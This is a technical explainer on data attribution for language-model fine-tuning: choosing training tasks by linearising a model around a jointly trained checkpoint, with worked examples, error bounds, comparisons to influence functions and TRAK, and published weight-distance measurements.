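# Data attribution by linearising a model around a shared checkpoint, and when fine-tuning stays local enough for it to work

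## Background: asking what a model would have learned from different data

Data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. Researchers usually pose this as a counterfactual question: how would the model behave if it had been trained on a different selection of the same data? The question often comes up in fine-tuning, where developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on a smaller collection that suits their purpose. Developers often have more candidate data than they should use, and they cannot tell which parts help by reading it.

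Alpaca, a typical collection, holds 52,000 instructions with answers, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Sorting them by verb ("edit", "describe", "arrange") gives 38 tasks. A developer who wants a model that does well on one further task, the target task, has to decide which of the 38 to include in the training mix. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalise this choice in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*. For a subset $S$ of the $n$ candidate tasks, the subset model is the model fine-tuned on the target task's data together with the data of every task in $S$. The subset loss $f(S)$ is that model's loss on held-out examples of the target task. The best selection is the $S$ with the smallest $f(S)$.

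Strictly, $f(S)$ is an average over training runs. The order of the examples and some initial values are random, so two runs on identical data end with somewhat different losses.

### What retraining costs

The direct way to learn $f(S)$ is to train the subset model and measure it. But $n$ tasks have $2^n$ subsets, or about 275 billion for 38 tasks.

Forward selection is the classical way to reduce the number of training runs. With the 38 Alpaca tasks, the developer trains on the target plus each task in turn, keeps the best task, then tries adding each of the remaining 37, and continues until the loss stops falling. This takes at most 38 + 37 + … + 1 = 741 training runs, or $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ tasks. Later runs are longer because each trains on more tasks. The total training is therefore equivalent to as many as $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$ single-task runs, roughly $n^3/6$, which comes to 9,880 for the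 38 tasks. For Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, the figures that Li and colleagues report imply something like 2,000 GPU hours.

Leave-one-out retraining takes far less compute. The developer trains once on all the tasks, then once more for each task with that task left out. This takes $n+1$ runs, which is 39 here but would be 52,001 if every Alpaca instruction were scored separately. The score of task $k$ is the loss with all the tasks minus the loss with all but $k$, so a negative score marks a task that helps. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, treat this score as the ground truth for what a task contributes. However, it only measures the effect of removing one task from the full mixture, and a task that adds nothing to the other 37 may still be valuable in a mixture of five.

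Where models are small enough, researchers have retrained them on different data. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, far less time than it takes to fine-tune a language model with billions of weights.

### Negative transfer

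The developer has to choose which data to train on because more data does not always help. Adding tasks to the training mix can make the model worse on the target than training on the target alone. This is called negative transfer, and it occurs when $f(S) > f(\emptyset)$.

Li and colleagues tested whether training on a second task can hurt performance on the first, using the Alpaca dataset. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on each of the 38 tasks alone, and then on each task together with one of the other 37, holding out a tenth of the data for validation. For 18 of the 38 tasks, training alone gave the better result. They don't make clear how they chose among the 37 possible partners or averaged over them, so we can tell from the count that harmful partners are common, but not how likely a random partner is to be harmful.

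They then took "arrange" as the target and added further tasks one at a time, using only tasks that had each lowered the loss when paired with "arrange" alone. The loss fell at first and then rose. (The rise began after one added task according to the main text, and after two according to the appendix.) So $f(S)$ is not monotone, and we can't reliably choose a set of tasks by testing each one separately and combining those that help. They also compared the directions in which the two tasks' data push the weights, for every pair of tasks. The similarity of those directions was a poor predictor of the loss that the pair produced, with a correlation below 0.2.

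A larger model has the same problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ten language-understanding datasets, singly and in all 45 pairs. With all weights trainable, 20 of the 45 pairs did worse than single-task training. The count rose to 27 with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning described below that uses fewer computing resources, and to 33 with a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision. Whether pairing two datasets hurts performance therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the data, and an attribution result for one recipe may not hold for another.

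### The tools

The function $h(x;\theta)$ gives the network's output on an input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. This output is a single number, such as the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. The gradient of the output, $\nabla h(x;\theta)$, has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss, but most of what follows concerns the gradient of the output.

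A first-order Taylor expansion uses that gradient to predict the output at nearby weights. Let $\theta^\ast$ be one fixed set of weights, the shared checkpoint. Then

$$h(x;\theta) \approx h(x;\theta^\ast) + \nabla h(x;\theta^\ast)^\top(\theta-\theta^\ast).$$

The right-hand side is the linearised model, and $\theta-\theta^\ast$ is the displacement. For example, a toy network with one weight and output $\theta^2$ has the linearised model $9+6(\theta-3)$ at $\theta^\ast=3$. At $\theta=3.1$ the linearised model gives 9.6, while the true value is 9.61. At $\theta=4$ it gives 15 instead of 16. The error is a hundred times larger for ten times the displacement, which is why distance from the checkpoint matters so much. The linearised model is linear only in the weights, and it is still as complicated a function of the input text as the network's outputs and gradients.

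Most of the experiments on this subject use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and training only a correction $BA$, so that the layer uses $W_0+BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is zero and the model is initially identical to the original. The low rank restricts which corrections are possible but does not limit their size.

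The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their output gradients:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla h(x;\theta^\ast)^\top\nabla h(x';\theta^\ast).$$

A small training step on $x'$ also shifts the output on $x$ if the two gradients point the same way, but has no first-order effect on it if they are perpendicular. In a linearised model, the kernel stays fixed during training, and fitting the model becomes a regression problem with well-understood solutions. In a real network, the gradients change as the weights change. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, therefore say that fine-tuning shows "kernel behavior" only if the expansion predicts each change in the output and the gradients stay close to what they were before training. This behavior was originally proved for infinitely wide networks with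 random starting weights. Pretrained language models have finite width and start fine-tuning from learned weights, so whether they show kernel behavior needs separate argument and measurement.

An influence function estimates what happens to a prediction when one training example counts for slightly less, and so approximates leave-one-out retraining without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual form for a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$:

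$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss on an example and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Reading from the right, $\nabla L(z)$ is the pull that $z$ exerts on the weights, $H^{-1}$ converts the loss of that pull into a shift of the weights, and $\nabla L(z')$ converts the shift into a change of loss on the test example. A positive value means that removing $z$ would hurt. The derivation needs weights that sit at a true minimum of the training loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction, and as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, neural networks usually violate both conditions. An influence function is also a derivative at one particular mixture of data. Dropping half the tasks is a large step away from that mixture.

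The linear surrogate, or linear datamodel, is a regression that predicts $f(S)$ as a constant plus one fixed contribution for each task in $S$:

$$g(S)=\alpha+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i.$$

To fit this additive model, researchers need the values of $f$ on a sample of random subsets. They can then predict $f$ for any other subset by adding the contributions of its members. Ilyas and colleagues found that this crude form worked well for their image classifiers, with a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual outputs on new subsets. For task selection, *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (Li, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.8, averaged over 16 evaluations, and proves that the number of subsets needed grows only a little faster than the number of tasks. Each of those subsets still requires a training run. A sum of fixed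 contributions also cannot reproduce the "arrange" result, where tasks that each helped alone did harm together. Additivity in the data is a separate assumption from linearity in the weights.

Researchers mostly compare attribution methods using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defined. To compute it, they draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For a given test example, they predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the data in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, whatever the size of its errors, and 0 means its ordering had no relation to the real one.

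Computing an LDS requires retraining many models, which attribution methods are meant to avoid. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500. Randomness in training also lowers the score, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) quantify this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If the variance due to training noise is $\lambda$ times the variance due to the choice of subset, and the evaluator averages $R$ runs per subset, the noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so with the customary five runs per subset, a perfect method would score only about 0.77. For GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, they estimated 0.39, which puts the ceiling near 0.96. A middling LDS can therefore reflect either a poor attribution method or noise in the evaluation.

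### The idea under examination

Linearisation avoids nearly all of the training. The developer fine-tunes the model once on all the tasks together and uses the resulting weights as the shared checkpoint, or meta-initialisation. At this checkpoint, the developer records the output and the gradient for every example. A small regression on the recorded gradients then replaces each further fine-tuning run. It estimates the weights that fine-tuning on a subset $S$ would have produced, and the developer uses them to estimate $f(S)$. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024) developed the method in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* because comparing 100 tasks pair by pair would have meant training nearly 5,000 models. The Alpaca study then applied it to language models of up to eight billion weights. Hongyang Zhang of Northeastern University co-wrote both papers, as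 well as the 2023, 2025 and 2026 papers on combining tasks described above, so tests by other groups deserve particular weight.

Linearising around a shared checkpoint relies on a locality assumption with two parts. The subset models must end near the checkpoint, and the network must be nearly linear over the distance they travel. Either part can fail while the other holds. The network may be strongly nonlinear even close to the checkpoint, or it may be nearly linear over a wider region that the subset models still move beyond. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) criticise several earlier papers on linearised fine-tuning for assuming that the model stays close enough without working out how far real and linearised training diverge.

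## The estimator, step by step

The linearisation method has two versions from 2024: Grad-TAG, which Li and colleagues ran on as many as 500 tasks, and GradEx, which Li and colleagues used in the Alpaca study. Both follow the same steps:

1. Train the shared checkpoint $\theta^\ast$ on all $n$ tasks, and compute each training example's output $h(x;\theta^\ast)$ and gradient $g=\nabla h(x;\theta^\ast)$ there.
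2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to a few hundred numbers or fewer, and store the result together with the output.
3. For each subset $S$ of interest, fit a logistic regression to the examples in $S$, with the shortened gradients as features. The fitted coefficients give an estimate of the displacement.
4. Evaluate the model with this displacement on held-out examples of the target task. The average loss is the estimate $\hat f(S)$.

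In the Alpaca example, forward selection proceeds as before, except that a regression replaces each of the 741 training runs. GradEx also has a variant that replaces the search with 1,000 random subsets, each containing three quarters of the tasks. It scores each task by the average estimated loss of the subsets that contain it, then selects the tasks that score below a threshold. In either case, the developer then fine-tunes the pretrained model on the chosen tasks in the ordinary way, so an estimation error can lead to a poor selection but does not otherwise affect the model's weights.

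Later versions change individual steps. EnsembleLoRA (Li and colleagues, 2025) skips the joint training and expands around the pretrained model itself. This takes less compute, but the displacement then has to cover everything the model learns during fine-tuning, whereas a jointly trained checkpoint leaves only the difference between training on $S$ and training on everything. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to networks whose tasks share their early layers and branch apart later. To choose the branches at one layer, it freezes the layers below, trains the rest jointly, and expands only in the weights just trained. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies the regression to reinforcement learning, where the checkpoint is a policy trained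 on all tasks and samples with larger rewards get more weight in the fit. The 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues adds a penalty on large displacements and computes the target loss differently. Both changes affect how far we can trust the result, as we discuss below.

### From the expansion to a regression

Suppose the task is a yes/no question with label $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and $h(x;\theta)$ is the log-odds that the network gives to $+1$. The training loss on one example is

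$$\ell(\theta)=\log\left(1+\exp(-y\,h(x;\theta))\right),$$

which is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The network's output depends on $\theta$ in a complicated way. The estimator replaces it with the first-order expansion, writing $z=\theta-\theta^\ast$ for the displacement:

$$\hat\ell(z)=\log\left(1+\exp\left(-y\left[h(x;\theta^\ast)+g^\top z\right]\right)\right).$$

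Everything in this formula except $z$ is now a recorded number. It is the loss of a logistic regression with features $g$, coefficients $z$ and a fixed offset $h(x;\theta^\ast)$ for each example. The developer averages it over the $n_S$ examples on which the subset model would train:

$$\hat L_S(z)=\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log\left(1+\exp\left(-y\left[h(x;\theta^\ast)+g^\top z\right]\right)\right).$$

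This function is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and standard software can minimise it without running the network. Because of the offsets, the fit depends mostly on examples that the checkpoint predicts wrongly or with low confidence, while those it already predicts correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing.

(The GradEx paper at one point describes $h$ as the log loss in the binary case. The derivation only works if $h$ is the log-odds.)

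The same formula works for questions with more than two possible answers if $h$ is the log-odds of the correct answer and every label is $+1$. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct answer, then $h=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\log(1+e^{-h})$ equals $-\log p$, the usual loss. Zhang and colleagues instead keep one output per class and fit a multinomial logistic regression. When a task has several outputs in sequence, as in the branching-network experiments, each output has its own gradient and its own term in the sum.

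### Why random projection preserves the fit

Full gradients take up too much storage. With ten million trainable weights and four bytes per number, the gradients of Alpaca's 52,000 examples would fill about two terabytes. Reduced to 100 numbers each, they take up about 20 megabytes.

The shortening uses a matrix $P$ with $p$ rows, one per trainable weight, and $d$ columns. Its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Each gradient $g$ becomes $\tilde g=P^\top g$. To see what happens to inner products, take any two vectors $g$ and $v$, and let $r_1,\dots,r_d$ be the columns of $P$ rescaled so that their entries have variance 1. Then

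$$(P^\top g)^\top(P^\top v)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(r_k^\top g)(r_k^\top v).$$

When we multiply out one term of the sum, products of different entries of $r_k$ average to zero and squares average to one, so the term's expected value is $g^\top v$. The projected inner product is therefore the mean of $d$ independent, unbiased estimates of $g^\top v$, and its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

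For two perpendicular vectors, the standard deviation of the error is $\lVert g\rVert\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt d$, which is 10% of the product of their lengths for $d=100$ and 5% for $d=400$. The error scales with the vectors' lengths, not with their inner product, so two perpendicular gradients can have a small nonzero inner product after projection. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends the argument to many vectors. Large errors become exponentially unlikely as $d$ grows, so $d$ need only increase with the logarithm of the number of vectors, regardless of the network's size.

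The regression depends on the examples' gradients $g_i$ only through their inner products. The gradient of $\hat L_S$ with respect to $z$ is a weighted sum of the $g_i$, so gradient descent from $z=0$ can only reach displacements of the form $z=\sum_i a_i g_i$. The predicted change in the output on a new input $x$ is then $\sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)$, where $K(x,x_i)$ is the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and $x_i$, known as the neural tangent kernel at the checkpoint. The predictions therefore change little under the projection if it roughly preserves $K$.

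Researchers have chosen $d$ mostly by trial and error. GradEx uses 100 because its error on FLAN-T5-Base, a small language model, stopped falling beyond that. Grad-TAG uses 200, while EnsembleLoRA and the reinforcement-learning version use 400.

The regression yields $d$ coefficients, $\hat u_S$, and the 2024 and 2025 versions turn them back into a full set of weights:

$$\hat\theta_S=\theta^\ast+P\hat u_S.$$

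The next step is to run the real network at $\hat\theta_S$ on the target task. Projecting a displacement and mapping it back multiplies its length by about $\sqrt{p/d}$, which is a factor of about 58 in Grad-TAG's main experiment, where $p=683{,}370$ weights and $d=200$. The added length points in random directions. It changes the linearised outputs only by the projection error we have already counted, but the real network may be nonlinear along those directions, and the regression does not prevent $\hat\theta_S$ from landing where the linearisation is poor.

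Zhang and colleagues' version avoids this problem by also projecting the gradients of the test examples and computing the outputs for those examples as $h(x;\theta^\ast)+\tilde g^\top\hat u_S$, so it never runs the network at the estimated weights. But the estimate then relies on the linearisation for the test examples as well as the training examples.

### An example with one weight

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single weight and squared loss. The two groups of data, A and B, have one example each. The residual $r$ is the correct value minus the checkpoint's output.

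- Group A has gradient 2 and residual 0.5, so the output is too low by 0.5, and raising the weight by 1 would raise it by 2.
- Group B has gradient 1 and residual −1, so the output is too high by 1.

For a displacement $z$, the linearised loss on a subset $S$ is $\sum_{i\in S}(r_i-g_iz)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$z_S=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}g_ir_i}{\sum_{i\in S}g_i^2}.$$

With both groups, the numerator is $2\times0.5+1\times(-1)=0$, so the displacement is 0. The checkpoint is optimal for A and B together, as expected after training on both. The displacement is $1/4=0.25$ for A alone and $-1/1=-1$ for B alone. The two groups' gradients are equal and opposite at the checkpoint, so removing one group lets the other move the weight.

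Now suppose the target task has one example, with gradient 1 and residual 0.2. Its estimated loss is $(0.2-z_S)^2$, which is 0.0025 after training on A, 0.04 after training on both and 1.44 after training on B. The developer would choose A alone. All three estimates come from the same recorded gradients and residuals, with no further training.

The displacements are not additive, since those for A and B sum to −0.75, while the displacement for both groups together is 0. Fitting a regression for each subset can therefore capture interactions between groups, even though the model is linear in its weights.

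The displacement for B is also four times as long as the one for A. If the real network curves as the toy network $\theta^2$ does, the linearisation error is 16 times as large for B as for A. The estimates are least reliable for the subsets that differ most from the full mixture.

### When the regression has no minimum

In this example, squared loss gives every subset a definite solution, but logistic loss may not. For a single training example with label $+1$, gradient 2 and log-odds 0 at the checkpoint, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-2z})$, which falls from 0.69 at the checkpoint to 0.13 at $z=1$ and 0.00005 at $z=5$. It keeps falling as $z$ grows, so no finite $z$ minimises it.

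The same thing happens with many examples if they are linearly separable, meaning that some direction $u$ satisfies $y\,\tilde g^\top u>0$ for every one of them. Moving further along $u$ always improves every prediction. Before projection, such a direction typically exists if the network has more weights than examples. Projection leaves fewer directions, which makes separability less common but still possible. If the projected gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples, the data are separable whatever the labels. EnsembleLoRA uses 400 dimensions, and COPA, one of its datasets, has 360 training examples, so COPA on its own would be separable under this condition.

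Grad-TAG, GradEx and EnsembleLoRA all define the estimate as the point that minimises the unpenalised loss. On separable data no such point exists, so the solver returns the point where its stopping rule halted it, which can be far from the checkpoint. Real fine-tuning also stops before it reaches a minimum (in the GradEx experiments on distance, it stops when the validation loss stops falling), but there is no particular reason to expect the two stopping points to match.

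Zhang and colleagues add an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2$, to the regression loss, so that it always has exactly one minimum. In the single-example case, the minimum is at $z\approx1.32$ for $\lambda=0.1$ and at $z\approx2.24$ for $\lambda=0.01$. The choice of $\lambda$ partly determines how far the estimated weights lie from the checkpoint, so a penalised estimate that stays close is weak evidence that real fine-tuning does too.

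### The error bound

For Grad-TAG, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the training loss of the estimated weights, and Zhang and colleagues restate it in 2026:

$$L_S(\hat\theta_S)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\in\mathcal D}L_S(\theta)+2\delta+4GD\epsilon.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $L_S(\theta)$ is the real network's average training loss on the data in $S$ when its weights are $\theta$.
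- $\mathcal D$ is the region of weights under consideration, and $D$ is its radius.
- $\delta$ is an upper limit on the average absolute error of the linear expansion over each task's training data.
- $G$ is the length of the longest output gradient at the checkpoint.
- $\epsilon$ is the relative distortion of inner products by the random projection. To achieve a given $\epsilon$, the number of dimensions $d$ must be of order $\log p/\epsilon^2$ in the 2024 statement and $\log N/\epsilon^2$ in the 2026 one, where the lemma needs $N$ to be the number of vectors.

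The proof relies on the logistic loss never changing by more than the output does. At the best weights in the region, replacing the network's outputs with linearised ones therefore raises the loss by at most $\delta$. Projecting adds at most $2GD\epsilon$, since two points in a region of radius $D$ can be $2D$ apart. The minimum of the projected regression is therefore at most $\delta + 2GD\epsilon$ above the loss of the best weights. Going back from the regression to the real network adds at most the same amount again, which gives a total of at most $2\delta + 4GD\epsilon$.

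Two details of the proof need correcting, though neither makes the bound false. First, both papers express the projection error as a fraction of the inner product, which random projection cannot guarantee for nearly perpendicular vectors. The error should be a fraction of the product of the vectors' lengths, which gives the same $2GD\epsilon$. Second, mapping the projected solution back to the full parameter space needs no allowance for projection error, because $g^\top(P u)$ and $(P^\top g)^\top u$ are equal. This step does require $\hat\theta_S$ to lie inside the region where $\delta$ holds, and the stretching by $\sqrt{p/d}$ may put it outside. The 2026 restatement also has no term for the L2 penalty, which can raise the solution's training loss.

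The bound is loose at the dimensions people use. With $d=100$, $\epsilon$ is at least about 0.1. If fine-tuning changes the linearised log-odds of even one example by 1, then $2GD$ is at least 1 and the projection term is at least 0.2. For comparison, assigning probability 0.5 to each answer to a yes/no question gives a loss of 0.69. A bound this loose cannot explain why the estimates would be accurate to a percent or so, and a developer cannot use it to tell which of two similar subsets is better.

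It also leaves out three things the method needs. First, the bound assumes that $\delta$ is small throughout the region. Researchers can measure the linearisation error at the end points of some fine-tuning runs, but small errors there would not show that $\delta$ is small everywhere the regression might search.

Second, the bound concerns the training loss on $S$, while $f(S)$ is a loss on held-out examples of the target task.

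Third, it does not show that real training reaches the same solution. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, whose gradient is $(1,0)$ and whose residual is 1. Every displacement $(1,c)$ fits that example exactly. If the target example has gradient $(0,1)$, its output shifts by $c$, so two solutions with the same training loss can have very different target losses. In this linear model, gradient descent from the checkpoint reaches $c=0$, because it only moves along the training example's gradient. But the language-model experiments in the Grad-TAG paper train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately, so its path may leave the span of the training gradients.

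### One Newton step or a full solve

Influence functions and TRAK, the method by Park and colleagues that introduced the LDS, also rely on gradients at trained weights. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) formally sets out TRAK's three approximations: linearising the model around its trained weights, randomly projecting the gradients, and using a closed formula to approximate the effect of leaving out one example. Grad-TAG and GradEx also make the first two, but they fit a regression for each subset instead of using the formula.

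The closed formula comes from Newton's method, which minimises a function by fitting a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point, jumping to the quadratic's minimum, and repeating. TRAK takes a single step instead of repeating until the regression is solved. In the single-example case with $\lambda=0.1$, the first Newton step goes from 0 to 0.91, short of the minimum at 1.32, because the curvature of the logistic loss falls as the prediction becomes more confident.

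Influence functions simplify further by keeping the curvature of the full data set no matter which examples are removed. The version of TRAK that Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline does the same. In the one-weight example, the full data have a curvature of $2^2+1^2=5$ (up to a constant), so the influence function predicts that removing B moves the weight by $1/5=0.2$ and removing A moves it by $-0.2$. The correct changes are 0.25 and −1. The prediction for B is fairly close because B supplies only a fifth of the curvature, but the prediction for A is off by a factor of five because A supplies the rest.

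A single step is often good enough when the change to the data is small. Zhang and colleagues trained a penalised logistic regression on 455 examples from a breast-cancer data set and found a correlation of 0.97 between influence-function estimates and the results of removing each example and retraining. A full solve for every removal would add little there. A single step may be less accurate for choosing among fine-tuning tasks, because a candidate subset may leave out half of the data and its curvature can then differ greatly from that of the full set.

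An even simpler score, based on the effect of one gradient step, is the inner product of a dataset's average loss gradient with the target's. Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, start from this score and point out that it ignores redundancy. In their example the target gradient is $(1,1)$, two identical datasets have gradient $(1,0.1)$, and another has $(0,1)$. The identical datasets score 1.1 each and the other scores 1, so a developer who can afford two datasets would buy the same data twice. They instead solve one quadratic program that weighs all the datasets jointly, so that similar ones compete for weight. Solving a separate regression for each subset also accounts for redundancy, because adding an exact copy of a dataset to itself leaves the average loss, and therefore the solution, unchanged.

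The full solve is exact only for the linearised model. If the real network departs from its linearisation, solving the regression more precisely does not reduce the resulting error.

### What it costs

On the 38 Alpaca tasks with Llama-3-8B, forward selection with GradEx took 117 GPU hours, 17.6 times less computation than with real fine-tuning. Estimating the losses of random subsets took 120 GPU hours, 43.3 times less than with real fine-tuning. Each regression took under two seconds on an ordinary processor. Joint training and computing gradients take up most of the computation, and the estimation stage takes up less than a tenth.

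The saving depends on how many subsets share the fixed computation. For 2,000 subsets of 100 text-classification tasks, Grad-TAG needed 42.6 times less computation than training on each subset. For 20 subsets of six image tasks, it needed only 9.5 times less. The saving also depends on the number of checkpoints, because Grad-TAG can train several independently and average their estimates to reduce the effect of randomness in training. In its pairwise experiment on 100 tasks, going from one checkpoint to five cut the saving from about 130 times to 45. EnsembleLoRA, which needs no joint training, has a reported saving of 105 times, and the gradients account for over 80% of the remaining computation.

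### The four premises

These savings are worth having if $\hat f(S)$ is close enough to $f(S)$ to choose between subsets. The argument that it is has four premises, of which the first two make up the locality assumption:

1. **Subset models end near the shared checkpoint.** The recorded outputs and gradients describe the network only around $\theta^\ast$. In the GradEx experiments, the subset models that supply the true losses start from the pretrained weights, not from the checkpoint, so they have to arrive in its neighbourhood by a different route.

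2. **The network is nearly linear over that distance.** This depends on how quickly the gradients change along the way.

3. **The regression finds what training would find.** Even in a perfectly linear network, the two can differ on the target task if they fit the training data in different ways. The penalty, the projection, the optimiser and the point at which training stops all influence which solution each one reaches.

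4. **The remaining error is smaller than the differences between subsets.** An estimate within 1% of the true loss sounds accurate, but it cannot reliably order two subsets whose losses differ by half a percent. An error that raises all the estimates equally does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The damaging errors are those that vary from subset to subset, as they would in the one-weight example, where the displacement for B is four times as long as the one for A.

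## Do subset models end near the shared checkpoint?

There are four arguments for expecting subset models to end near the shared checkpoint, and all of them have gaps.

The first is that the checkpoint has already learned every task in the subset. After joint training on all 38 Alpaca tasks, fine-tuning on 19 of them should have little left to correct. In the GradEx paper, Li and colleagues compare this with MAML, a method that trains a model so that a few further steps adapt it to a new task. But this argument holds only to the extent that the tasks agree, and groups A and B in the one-weight example did not. The developer also most needs a good estimate when tasks conflict.

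GradEx also appeals to flatness, the tendency of the loss to change slowly around a minimum when a network has far more weights than it needs. Flatness alone doesn't keep the weights near the checkpoint. In the same example, training on group A alone moves the weight by $r/g=0.5/2$, so halving the gradient would double the distance to A's own minimum. Flatness keeps the weights close to the checkpoint only if training stops early, because a smaller gradient also slows training.

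Fine-tuning runs are usually short. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual optimisers, move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 600 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ can move a weight by about 0.003 at most. This limit grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the learning rate.

Li and colleagues attribute the small distances they measured partly to LoRA freezing most of the weights. But the low rank doesn't limit the size of the correction, and the average distance was only about a third larger when they trained all the weights.

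### A bound on the movement

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove a bound that combines the quality of the initial fit with the length of training:

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\rVert\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_t$ the weights after training for a time $t$, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The other factors are:

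- $\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\rVert$, the initial residual. This is the gap between the model's outputs and the correct values at the start, taken over all the training examples together.
- $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the most that the outputs on the training data can change per unit of movement in the weights, anywhere in a ball around $\theta_0$.
- $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, the effective training time. $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that pulls the weights back towards $\theta_0$. Without a penalty this factor is simply $t$, and with one it never exceeds $1/\lambda$.

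The distance the weights move is at most their maximum speed times the training time. Gradient descent moves the weights at a speed equal to the length of the loss gradient, which for squared loss is at most $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ times the current residual. Training doesn't increase the residual, so the speed never exceeds $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ times the initial residual.

This strengthens the first argument that subset models end near the shared checkpoint. If joint training has cut the residual on $S$ to a tenth of its original size, further training on $S$ can move the weights only a tenth as far in the same time, other things being equal.

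However, the bound applies only to a run that starts at $\theta_0$. If a subset model starts from the pretrained weights instead, it and the shared checkpoint are each within a bounded distance of those weights, but they can be as far from each other as the sum of the two distances.

The bound also assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, whereas most language-model fine-tuning uses cross-entropy and AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so fine-tuning from a well-fitted checkpoint takes nearly full-length steps even when the gradients are small. A small residual therefore no longer guarantees a short path, although the steps may partly cancel if their directions are mostly noise.

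Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' experiments fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA and AdamW. Without a penalty, the weights moved by 0.96 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and by 2.52 on SST-2, a larger set of film-review sentences. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 50 lowers the ceiling $1/\lambda$ fifty-fold, but the distance on CoLA only fell from 0.61 to 0.28. The bound correctly predicts that the distance shrinks, but it is a poor guide to how much. These distances are absolute, so we can't compare them with the percentages that other papers report.

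### The published distances

Four of the papers on linearised estimation report relative distances. All four have Dongyue Li as first author, so the table identifies them by method.

| Method | Models | Reported distance | Reference norm | Subset run starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradEx, Li and colleagues | One language model | 0.25% on average with all weights trainable, 0.19% with LoRA | All weights of the shared checkpoint | Not specified with the measurement |
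| EnsembleLoRA, Li and colleagues | Llama-3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights | 0.05% to 0.18% | All weights of the pretrained model | Pretrained model, which is also the anchor |
| Grad-TAG, Li and colleagues | A graph network and a language model | Under 10% for 94% of subset models | Weights of the shared checkpoint | Shared checkpoint |
| Branching networks, Li and colleagues | Four graph networks and four language models | Typically under 10% | Fine-tuned weights; for language models, the LoRA adapter only | Shared checkpoint |

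The EnsembleLoRA range covers four ways of training a small set of added weights: LoRA, adapter tuning (which inserts small trainable modules between the layers), and a version of each that stores the original weights at low precision. LoRA moved the weights by 0.16% on the smallest model and 0.12% on the largest. Adapter tuning moved them by 0.05% to 0.09%.

The relative distances reported for language models are about fifty times larger in the branching-network study than in the EnsembleLoRA study, but they have different denominators, so they don't show that the models moved fifty times as far. Suppose that a model's weights have a norm of 1,000, its adapter has a norm of 10, and fine-tuning changes the adapter by a vector of length 1. The same change is 0.1% of the whole model's norm and 10% of the adapter's.

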